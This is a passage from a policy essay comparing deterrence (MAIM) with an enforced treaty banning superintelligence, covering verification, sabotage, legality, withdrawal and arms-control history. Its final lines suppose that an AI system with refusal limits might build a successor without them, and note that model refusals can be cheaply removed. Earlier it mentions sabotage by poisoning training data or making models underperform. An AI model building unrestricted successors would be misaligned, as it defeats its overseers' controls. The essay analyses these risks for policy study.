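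The agreement would also last longer. The hidden 1.5% is about six doublings smaller than the whole stock, and each doubling takes six months, so the window would reach its critical length about 36 months later, at month 55. At that point in a five-year pause, the leader would be due to restart before the follower could catch up. But the margin is small. If inspectors missed 3% of the chips, the window would reach its critical length at month 49, with 11 months of the pause left. A real breakout could also be faster, because Plan A would freeze AI at a much more capable level than Gan's example does.

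Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out the secrets it exposes. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this exposure helps explain why arms control is so rare, because inspections that reassure a rival can also show it where to attack. Subtracting the harm from exposure from each country's gain gives a rough idea of how much exposure it could tolerate. With a 12-month window, deterrence uses up 0.86 of the 1.5 that each country gains, so the agreement fails if exposure harms either of them by more than 0.64. If both countries could cheat only with the hidden 1.5%, deterrence would use up about 0.43, and each could tolerate harm of up to 1.07.

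Openness can also shorten the window. If inspectors or published research helped the follower learn from the leader twice as fast, it could catch up with a paused leader in about nine months instead of 12. Limiting the follower to 1.5% of its chips would more than compensate, lengthening the window to about 16 months, but only if the control of chips was reliable. If a country revealed its methods while its rival kept a large secret data centre, the rival could catch up sooner.

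A government that wants a pause therefore probably has more to gain than to lose from openness about its chips. The number and location of a country's chips are sensitive, but rivals can already discover much of this from satellites and sales records, and chip controls provide most of the extra time. Openness about research is harder to justify. An inspector may be able to memorise a new algorithm, and Scher's most promising ways of checking research without revealing it still need work. The United States, as the leader, would have more to lose from such leaks than China. It could reasonably offer to let inspectors into its data centres before its laboratories, but detecting small research projects would then depend on whistleblowers and spies, much as it does under MAIM.

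## Who would stop a violator, and whether a ban needs the same threats

Detecting a violation achieves little unless somebody stops it. Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM's tools "the scaffolding for legitimately enforceable agreements". Some of the firmest supporters of a ban also want it backed by force. Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI in a 2023 op-ed for TIME. David Abecassis's essay for MIRI quotes Yudkowsky's view that signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement violated it.

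If a ban and deterrence can both end in an air strike, a ban might just be deterrence with published rules. MIRI's draft treaty is the best test of this because it describes enforcement in more detail than the other proposals.

### The steps before force

Under the articles that Scher and colleagues wrote on disputes and enforcement, a case against a member could go through four stages:

1. Another member raises a concern. The accused government must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, allows ten.
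2. The Executive Council orders a short-notice inspection, and the accused government must open the site within 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these a year.
3. If the council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, make the country give up AI chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include hacking the project, seizing its chips and bombing its hardware.

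Except in an emergency, treaty members would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before attacking a violator. Countries outside the treaty, already cut off from new chips, could face the same sanctions and attacks.

The deadlines add up to about a week, which is short compared with the response windows of several months in Gan's model. Voting is a bigger obstacle because the United States and China must both agree before the council can act. Either could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding that it is guilty.

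The draft deals with this by letting any member with "credible evidence" of a project aimed at superintelligence attack it without the council's permission. The council reviews the attack afterwards, but an American or Chinese attacker could again block a decision against itself. The United States and China could therefore police smaller countries together, but the arrangement between them would be close to MAIM.

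| | MAIM | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who may act | Any state that is able to | Any member, subject to review afterwards |
| Evidence | Mainly espionage at first | Inspections, declarations and informants as well as espionage |
| Trigger | A project that looks like a bid for dominance | A violation aimed at building superintelligence |
| Does the attacker identify itself? | Not necessarily | Yes, at once or as soon as security permits |
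| Has the target accepted the rule? | No | Yes, if it is a member |

The treaty also restricts the attacker, which must publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must limit harm to civilians where practical, and it may not take territory or try to overthrow the attacked country's government. Other members promise not to retaliate against an attack that follows these rules. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave such threats unstated. They state theirs explicitly because they consider deterrence "core to the effectiveness of the agreement" and want to make the threat harder to abuse.

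### Does sabotage cost enough to deter?

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that a threat of sabotage would stop a determined state. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, the three argue that a state loses essentially as much by halting its AI programme as by suffering a MAIM attack, because the programme ends either way, so it might as well try to continue.

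Suppose halting is worth H to a state, a wrecked project is worth W and a successful one is worth V. If sabotage works with probability s, the threat deters only when

s(H − W) > (1 − s)(V − H).

With the earlier illustrative payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a wrecked project and 12 for success, sabotage deters a state only if its chance of working, s, exceeds 18%. If a wrecked project leaves the state with 9 instead of 1, s must exceed 67%. If a wrecked project leaves the state as well off as mutual restraint would (W = H), as Rehman and his colleagues suggest, sabotage cannot deter unless it is certain to work.

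So much depends on what a state gets from halting. If its rival also stops, halting is worth much more than being sabotaged while the rival carries on. Under MAIM, a state that halts has to rely on its own threats to hold the rival back. A treaty adds inspections, which raise H, and sanctions, which lower W. If sanctions take another 4 from a failed violator, lowering W from 9 to 5, the necessary probability falls from 67% to 29%.

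Abecassis doubts that sabotage would be reliable. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on chips with different designs, run by different companies, and operators could limit the damage by switching off the power.

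Hendrycks and colleagues describe quieter methods, such as using insiders to tamper with training data or hackers to make the finished model underperform. If these fail, they see missile strikes as an option, since nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Both points can be true, since an industry can survive the loss of any one building. A country with 10 million H100s could build more than 400 clusters of the size that Nesov thinks could match the first Fable 5 model.

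The country could also replace the chips it lost. If its computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the chips delivered over the next six months will provide as much computing power as it has now. An attack that destroyed every chip it owned but left its suppliers alone would set its stock back by six months, plus the time needed to rebuild the data centres. Destroying 11% would set it back by less than a month. Sabotage would cause a much longer delay if other countries also cut off the supply of chips, which MIRI's treaty would let them do together. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists chip factories as targets, but an attack on a factory in Taiwan would harm far more than one AI project.

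Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project, as they argue in defending the escalation ladder. They also doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a strong response. Their reply is more convincing for a cautious government than for one that believes the winner will rule the world, because for the latter V is enormous and a few months' delay changes little.

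Mazarr also argues that the threat of attack gives a state a reason to hurry and to hide its work, since it could presumably prevent the attack if it reached superintelligence first. He and his colleagues warned that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, leaving both ready to strike at the slightest provocation.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

In April 2025, Abecassis published a list of seven conditions that a threat has to meet, drawing on Mazarr's earlier work on deterrence. He later helped write MIRI's treaty. The right-hand column applies his conditions to that treaty.

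| Condition | MAIM, according to Abecassis | MIRI's treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach the feared outcome without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because general improvements also advance AI research | Met at first, but better algorithms would weaken it |
| Others can monitor the line | Very hard from outside | Feasible for large clusters, doubtful for small ones |
| Others can communicate it clearly | No precise definition | Met for computing power, less so for research |
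| The threatening state has the means | It can probably delay a project but not stop it | The same weapons, plus joint control of chip supplies |
| It has the will | Doubtful for open attacks | Perhaps stronger, since members have promised not to retaliate |
| The cost outweighs the gain | Doubtful when the prize may be world dominance | A higher cost, but the same prize |
| The target responds to costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear or ambition could override caution | Equally uncertain |

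The treaty best meets the conditions that concern the line itself. It does much less to stop a government that wants superintelligence badly enough to risk a war. Abecassis argues that MAIM would have to threaten targets outside AI to deter such a government, and that this would make MAIM more dangerous. A treaty's members could begin with sanctions, which also reach beyond AI but are much less likely to cause a war.

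The last condition could help either approach. Leaders often avoid gambles that look good on average, so a high chance of losing a huge investment may be enough to deter them. But Abecassis notes that uncertainty can encourage worst-case thinking. A government might let private companies race because it feared that intervening would spoil its only chance of winning.

### The temptation to attack first

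A preventive attack is meant to stop a danger that may arise later, while a pre-emptive one is meant to stop an imminent attack. MIRI's treaty calls its protective actions pre-emptive, but bombing a project that might produce superintelligence in a year or two would be preventive in the usual sense.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash at RAND, provides a framework for judging when AGI might tempt states into war. A state might attack to secure the advantages of AGI for itself or to deny them to a rival. The newsletter Import AI, discussing their research, concludes that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It warns that explaining the technology's potential to policymakers could make them more willing to attack.

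A government has to believe that superintelligence would be decisive or uncontrollable before it will accept a ban, but a government that believes this could also decide to bomb a rival's data centre. If campaigners convince officials before a treaty exists, the risk of war may rise for a time. That is a reason to have a draft treaty ready, and is partly why Scher and colleagues wrote theirs.

Mazarr thinks the temptation to attack will be weaker than MAIM assumes. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no single moment would look like the last chance to act. He wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also hide, disperse and protect their data centres, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare society for accidents and misuse. *The AGI Rideout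 Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient so that the United States can deter conflict without disrupting its own progress.

Neither plan fits easily with an enforced ban. A government can't promise never to attack a rival's AI project while reserving the right to do so as a last resort, and it can't hide its chips while bringing them together at monitored sites. Mazarr's approach would suit a gradual transition and might prevent a needless war, but it couldn't stop a project that suddenly accelerated. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the kind of limited but serious incident he expected. Anthropic's doubled pace of progress could be one more small step or the start of the rapid change he considers unlikely.

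### What a published rule changes

A treaty makes an attack based on a false alarm less likely. Today most large data centres are legal and harmless, so an outsider has to guess which ones are dangerous. Suppose spies raise the alarm about 90% of dangerous sites and 10% of harmless ones. If one site in 20 is dangerous, only 32% of alarms are correct. Under a treaty, most harmless operators would declare their sites. If half of the undeclared sites were dangerous, 90% of alarms about them would be correct. These numbers are invented, but they show how a treaty can make alarms much more reliable even if it barely improves spying.

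The target would also find the response easier to understand. A government that had ignored a formal question, refused an inspection and lost its access to chips would know why its data centre was under attack. Under MAIM, it might mistake the same attack for the start of a wider war.

However, some clear violations would not be dangerous enough to justify an attack, such as a university keeping 17 unregistered H100s in breach of MIRI's treaty. Since protective actions have to be necessary and proportionate, a government would still have to judge whether a project was likely to produce superintelligence. Governments have to make the same judgment under MAIM, but a treaty gives them more ways to investigate while they decide.

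Rehman and his colleagues call threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the real aggression and that sabotage would be self-defence. A country building superintelligence for medicine or economic growth would be unlikely to see its project as a bid for dominance. If it had signed a ban, its motives would matter less, because it would have broken a promise whatever it planned to use the system for.

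### Would enforcement be legal?

The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, with two main exceptions: Security Council authorisation and self-defence. MIRI's treaty relies on self-defence under Article 51, but that article applies if "an armed attack occurs", and training an AI system is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

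Scher and colleagues cite other precedents, including Stuxnet, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that governments sometimes attack weapons programmes, but not that the law allows it. The targets were much weaker than the attackers and had no nuclear weapons, so these cases are poor evidence of what the United States would do to China, or China to the United States.

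The Security Council would not help in that case either, because both countries have a veto. The two countries also could not make air strikes legal by agreeing to them in a treaty, because the UN Charter overrides other treaties. A government can consent to foreign force on its own territory, and African Union members have accepted in advance that the Union may intervene to stop crimes such as genocide. But a government caught violating an AI treaty would probably withdraw its consent, and a government that had not joined the treaty would not have consented in the first place.

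A treaty would do more to legitimise milder measures. No general rule of international law forbids countries from training powerful AI systems, so a state that sabotages one can't claim to be answering a violation. Under a ban, a breach would entitle other members to take countermeasures, which are proportionate acts that would normally be illegal but don't involve force. Countermeasures could include some cyberattacks. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* argues that most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, fall below the level of force, though other legal limits still apply. Many people think Stuxnet was a use of force, but no state has officially said so.

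*Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains that a data centre serving both civilians and armed forces may be a lawful target in a war, but only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. This law covers how armies may fight, so it would not make it lawful to start a war by attacking a data centre.

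Such attacks have already happened. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the Gulf. According to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), some banks in the United Arab Emirates reported outages, and Amazon told customers to move their work to other regions. In 2021, an accidental fire at a French data centre took 3.6 million web pages offline. Building data centres far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, would protect city residents but not the people who depend on the servers. A treaty could reduce the harm by keeping AI training separate from ordinary cloud services.

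The strikes in the Gulf make attacks on data centres less unthinkable than Wildeford and Delaney believed, but they took place during an existing conflict. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that states have usually committed sabotage in wartime and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI, but even if a ban strengthened the legal case for a strike, attacking a nuclear power would still be dangerous.

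### Having to fight or be seen to fail

A public ban can also make it harder for the governments that made it to ignore a violation, because if inspectors announce one and nobody acts, every other member learns that the ban is weak. A state practising MAIM can privately decide that a project isn't worth a war, and the world may never know it considered attacking.

Neither of the detailed drafts legally obliges a member to fight. MIRI's treaty says members "may" take protective actions, and the draft that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* requires them to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against projects in non-member countries. The pressure to fight would be political, as it was after Barack Obama warned Syria in 2012 that using chemical weapons would cross a red line. He held back after a large chemical attack in 2013, and critics said that American threats had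 lost their credibility. The threat still helped bring about an agreement under which Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons, but Syria used such weapons again in 2017.

This suggests that a treaty needs punishments that governments would carry out. In Gan's model, the punishment is restarting one's own AI programme. This threat is believable because a state that has been cheated would want to catch up anyway, but carrying it out revives the race the treaty was meant to stop.

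Scher and colleagues mention technical alternatives that their draft doesn't include. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's declared clusters, or they could place important clusters in third countries. They could also require new AI chips to have locks that stop the chips from working without regular approval from several governments. These locks have a political advantage over missiles, because other governments could stop a violator by refusing to renew approval for its chips. But each country would be giving its rival power over a large part of its economy, which the rival might use in a dispute over Taiwan. Older chips without locks would keep working, so governments would still have to find them.

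### Leaving an agreement lawfully

A state may want to leave an international ban without having cheated, perhaps because a country outside the ban is catching up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that NATO members and China have agreed to a compute cap and that none can forcibly stop another from breaking it. A damaged reputation would then be the main penalty for a violation. In this situation, a treaty that is too hard to leave may encourage states to break it.

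Finke distinguishes between relaxing a limit, for example by raising a compute cap, and ending the agreement. He judges possible conditions for doing either by four standards, in this order of importance:

- They should accurately reflect whether the risks of AI have fallen.
- They should preserve each state's freedom to change its mind.
- Everyone should be able to tell when they have been met.
- They should resemble conditions that have worked in earlier treaties.

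Accurate conditions for lifting a prohibition are hard to write because governments may sign it for different reasons. One may fear human extinction and another mass unemployment, so they could disagree about when the danger has passed. Companies would have a financial interest in meeting the conditions only on paper, and other groups might try to keep the limits after they are no longer useful. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of extinction over the next 25 years, or to judge whether researchers have solved a fixed list of technical problems. But a government might not want to leave such an important decision to experts who weigh the risks differently.

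A fixed end date is much easier to check, but companies that expected a ban to lapse could spend its last months preparing to race. Finke recommends combining the two approaches. The treaty would set up a new organisation at the start, which after a fixed period would specify the conditions for resuming AI development safely. This postpones the hardest argument, which the FLI statement leaves out, but members would still have to trust the organisation's answer.

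Finke would also let members withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. If a treaty has no withdrawal provision, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally doesn't let members leave unless they intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Members can all agree to end the treaty, and in rare cases one of them can leave by citing a fundamental change that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a non-member's realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify as such a change.

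He recommends four months' notice, compared with 12 in MIRI's treaty, based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a non-member started building one, members with a longer notice period might not be free to respond in time. But shorter notice gives the remaining members less time to react. In Gan's example, a follower that resumed work two years into a pause would overtake the leader in 5.7 months. Including the notice period, the leader would have 9.7 months before being overtaken with four months' notice, and 17.7 with 12.

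The two proposals also differ over what a departing state may do next. Finke's would let it resume AI development, while MIRI's would deny it large clusters and leave it still open to attack. A government that wanted superintelligence would therefore do better to cheat or leave unlawfully than to leave MIRI's treaty lawfully. Scher and colleagues accept this because they think any project could endanger everyone. They cite the sanctions the Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after the country had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions rested on the council's own powers, which the United States and China could block, and they didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme.

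For a country that has left or never joined, MIRI's ban is deterrence with published rules. But a member that complies can keep using its existing AI systems and can check that its rival has stopped too, while under MAIM it can expect little except not to be attacked. The threat of force is similar in both cases, but a ban gives governments more reasons to comply before anyone resorts to force.

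## What earlier arms control shows about unwritten and written restraint

Governments have limited their weapons through treaties, through matching public statements, and sometimes without saying anything. Signed limits have not always lasted. Whether a limit lasted has usually depended less on a signature than on whether each side could see what the other was doing and whether both still wanted the limit years later.

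### How a rule spreads between states

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, such as states. It describes a life cycle with three stages. First, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. Then other governments copy them in a "cascade", because they want to gain legitimacy, win approval or fit in. Finally, people take the standard so much for granted that they stop discussing it, as has happened with the ban on slavery.

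The cascade begins at a tipping point, which rarely comes before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, roughly a third of the total at the time, but about 48 more adopted it in the next 20 years. Sixty states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines in May 1997, and 124 did by December. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip or found a way to predict when they will, so the one-third figure only describes past cases.

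Support from 65 states, a third of today's UN members, would achieve little by itself for a ban on superintelligence, because some states are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. Britain and France, which produced landmines, mattered more to the campaign to ban them than countries that had never made or used any. The landmine ban spread without the United States, but a superintelligence ban without the United States or China would leave out many of the companies most able to break it.

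Norms also spread more widely across cultures when they prohibit physical harm to innocent people, especially when few steps separate the cause from the injury. Campaigners against landmines could show people the injuries, but ControlAI has to persuade governments with a forecast in which many steps separate a training run from a catastrophe.

A norm can spread before it becomes law, as women's suffrage did. But Finnemore and Sikkink say that writing it down helps, because a text settles what counts as a violation and how governments should respond. This matters more for superintelligence than it did for suffrage, because it is harder to tell whether a country is violating a ban on superintelligence than whether it lets women vote.

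### Why states leave promises unwritten

A government that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it. In *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991), the political scientist Charles Lipson argues that governments often choose informal agreements to avoid such a visible commitment. Informal agreements also need no ratification, attract less attention, and are quicker to make and easier to change. For example, John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 with an exchange of letters and secret spoken promises.

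Unwritten restraint may not be an agreement. In the early Cold War, the United States did not try to drive Soviet forces out of Eastern Europe, mainly because trying would have risked a war with little chance of success. It did not need a Soviet promise in return. Lipson counts restraint as cooperation only if each side gives something up because it expects the other to do the same. MAIM could produce restraint without any such bargain. A state that held back only because it feared sabotage could start racing as soon as its defences improved, without breaking any promise.

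The SALT II treaty of 1979, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, falls between unwritten restraint and a ratified treaty. The US Senate never ratified it, but Ronald Reagan largely observed its limits until 1986, even as he accused the Soviet Union of violations. Because the limits were written down, both governments still knew which ones they were supposed to observe.

Lipson's reasoning supports both unwritten and written agreements on AI. Rapid technical change makes a long, rigid treaty risky, because nobody knows which country it will favour in five years. But tacit agreements work best when they cover a few simple points, and a rule about training runs and chips needs a lot of detail. Reputation also matters least when the immediate stakes are highest, which is why Katzke and Futerman put little faith in public promises alone.

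### Why inspections are hard to accept

A state could remove others' fear that it will cheat on an arms control agreement by letting inspectors go wherever they liked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states don't do this because inspections also expose military secrets, a drawback that Gan's model leaves out.

In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. An agreement then has to meet two requirements. The first is that cheating must not pay. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, this means that

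[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the agreement saves by avoiding arming and conflict, G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is punished, and k is the cost of trying.

Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and λ, the chance of quick success, is 10%. Monitoring then has to expose at least 11% of unfinished attempts in each period if G is 30, and at least 44% if G is 60. If G is 30 but λ rises to 30%, the minimum is 71%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a fast route to a decisive weapon needs much closer monitoring.

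The second requirement is that inspections must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the agreement. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only violations, some agreement would always be possible, however decisive the weapon. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of cheating at once and be no worse off than without an agreement. For superintelligence, this makes keeping inspections narrow more important than reducing what a state would gain by building it. But the argument assumes that a state loses nothing by holding back until it discovers cheating. In Gan's model, the longer the leader pauses, the less time its rival needs to catch up.

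The history fits the theory fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so countries could monitor each other well enough through spies and newspapers. Aircraft factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. Large AI data centres are more like battleships, and AI research is more like aircraft production.

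Iraq shows that a government may obstruct inspectors for reasons other than hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors because they wanted to enter his palaces and question his security staff. American officials took this as evidence that he was hiding weapons, and the misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 invasion. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a government that kept inspectors out of a data centre to protect military secrets could face the same suspicion.

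A more encouraging example is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The negotiators settled for narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Plans to record traffic at the edge of a data centre follow the same principle.

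### Four attempts at restraint

The four cases below involve five agreements, because the first led from a moratorium to a treaty.

| Agreement | Form | Could others see a breach? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961 | Matching public statements | Yes in the atmosphere, not reliably underground | The Soviet Union openly resumed testing |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Treaty without inspectors | Yes | The superpowers moved their tests underground |
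| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Matching public statements | Only partly | Both sides made deep cuts, but Russia's were hard to confirm |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Treaty without verification | Rarely | The Soviet Union secretly broke it for almost two decades |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Treaty monitored by satellite | Yes, for large sites | It lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew |

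In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. That summer, experts meeting in Geneva concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, about a third of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the experts' report helped persuade President Eisenhower to offer a one-year halt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all carried out last-minute tests in September and October, then stopped while they negotiated a permanent ban.

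The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The United States lowered its demand from 20 a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five. The Soviet Union offered two or three, and sometimes none. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union had vastly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons it could deliver, and feared that inspections would expose this.

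The Soviet Union ended the moratorium openly, although American officials had worried about secret tests. *Summary of Print Volume VII*, from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, records that the Soviet Union announced its return to testing on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. It had carried out three tests by 5 September, so it must have prepared for them while the moratorium was still in force. Kennedy resumed underground tests that month but did not begin a series of atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because he worried about world opinion. A state could gain a similar head start by preparing to abandon an AI pause while still obeying its rules.

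The negotiators reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which needed inspectors to monitor. It banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which was possible because other countries could detect them from outside. In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had already offered to negotiate an atmospheric ban without inspections, but the Soviet Union had refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. By August 1963, politics had changed enough that both sides wanted this one. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened them, and Khrushchev was also quarrelling with China.

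The treaty reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow the arms race, as the Nuclear Museum explains. France and China did not sign, and both tested weapons in the atmosphere for years afterwards. The treaty turned the unwritten halt into law only for tests that were easy to detect. An AI treaty modeled on it would cover the largest training runs but not smaller experiments, which would give developers a reason to move their work into those experiments.

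**The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.** On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from ships. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added more in January 1992. The three leaders made these promises publicly but signed no agreement and gave each other no right to inspect.

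The initiatives were quick because both governments feared that a collapsing Soviet state would lose control of its warheads. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that this is part of a pattern in which the uncertainty that follows unrest or a change of leaders can make arms control possible. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, but without inspections, nobody outside Russia could be sure that it had kept all its promises. American officials later accused it of not doing so, and the US government has estimated that Russia still has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads.

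The restraint mostly held because neither government badly wanted the weapons it was giving up. Bush began the cuts before Moscow had replied, so he evidently thought many of them were worthwhile whatever the reply. An American president could announce a pause in AI just as quickly, but would be giving up something that many officials consider essential.

The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons but has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, then greatly expanded its secret programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

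In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries could not prove otherwise. They learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. Some Soviet scientists had believed the United States was cheating too. A trust dilemma can go wrong in this way when neither side can check what the other is doing.

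The Soviet biological weapons programme is the strongest historical argument against declaring an AI ban first and working out verification later. Biological laboratories are small and have legitimate uses, so the Biological Weapons Convention asked governments to trust one another about work they could not see. The stigma against these weapons drove the Soviet programme into hiding without ending it. Still, no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons. Finnemore and Sikkink add that written rules on biological and chemical weapons helped governments coordinate sanctions and inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

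**Missile defence.** The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is the closest of the four to a limit on superintelligence. If one superpower could shoot down the other's missiles that survived a first strike, the other would fear an attack and build more missiles. The treaty therefore let each country defend only two sites, and in 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one.

Satellites could detect the large radars and launch sites, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that better satellites explain why these negotiations succeeded when a similar attempt to freeze nuclear arsenals had failed in 1964. The two sides also didn't need the same motive. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) divides the aims of arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and finds that Richard Nixon's administration combined all three in negotiating the treaty.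 An American president might likewise support an AI cap to protect a lead, while a Chinese leader might support it to avoid falling further behind.

In 1983, American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviet Union denied the violation until 1989, then agreed to dismantle the radar. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process. It also says Washington continues to observe agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports this. Reagan's government publicly accused the Soviet Union but stayed in the treaty, and it could wait because one radar did not provide a national missile defence.

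The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended because American priorities changed, not because of cheating. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed, and the United States wanted defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States left in June 2002. Other written agreements have also failed when governments changed their minds. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three that are now abandoned, including the 1987 missile treaty, and notes that Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency measures in 2023.

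### Showing restraint without a treaty

A state that couldn't get a treaty might still try to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could do this while continuing to develop powerful AI. Restraint here means not using AI to threaten another country's survival, even if the United States could. Such a promise limits only how a state uses its power, so it is much weaker than a ban on superintelligence.

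They identify two reasons for rivals to doubt such a promise. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a state's behaviour today is weak evidence of what it would do with overwhelming power. The second, the type shift problem, is that an aggressive government may replace a peaceful one, or the peaceful one may change once domination becomes possible.

International relations scholars have long studied how states make promises believable by accepting costs. Patell and Guest apply four kinds of cost to this case:

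- With *tied hands*, a state pays only if it breaks its word, for example by losing its reputation. The loss may be too small to stop a state that could dominate everyone else.
- *Sunk costs* are paid at once, whatever happens later. An aggressive state would pay them too, since it gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable.
- *Instalment costs* come later but are also unavoidable, so they have the same weakness.
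- *Reducible costs* are paid at the start and recovered through good behaviour. A state might place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, but the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination.

A stronger option is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make the threatening action very difficult or impossible. A government might ensure that its AI systems lacked dangerous abilities or refused to help attack another country's sovereignty. Developers can't yet make such refusals reliable, and someone with access to a model's weights can often remove them cheaply. Even a system with these limits might help build a successor without them, or invent a weapon that works without AI.

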